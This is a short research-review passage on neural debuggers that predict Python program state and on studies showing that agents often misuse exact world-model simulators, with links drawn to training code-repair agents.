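An agent fixing a bug rarely needs a complete trace. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* trains models to respond to debugger commands, such as by predicting the variables after a jump to a chosen line. The code does not have to be runnable. A 32-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned from CWM, predicted 83.2% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when told to jump to the return line. Accuracy fell as the jumps skipped more of the program. The models usually identified the next line correctly, and most errors were in the values of variables. The researchers have not yet tested whether such a debugger helps an agent repair code.

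Even a perfect simulator may not help an agent that uses it poorly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on games, navigation and robot tasks. Before acting, the agents could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so the predictions were always correct. Average success fell for six of the nine models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. Some agents hardly used the simulator, while others kept simulating without making progress. Forcing them to simulate before every action made the results worse.

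These were not coding tasks, but the results resemble the loss in performance when Qwen3-32B was used in the repair loop without training. Accurate predictions would probably have reduced that loss but might not have removed it, since the model also ignored its feedback. Qian and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to teach agents when to simulate, with penalties for excessive calls. Maimon and colleagues' loop simulates every program on every public test, so it trains the model only in how to use the results, not in when to simulate.
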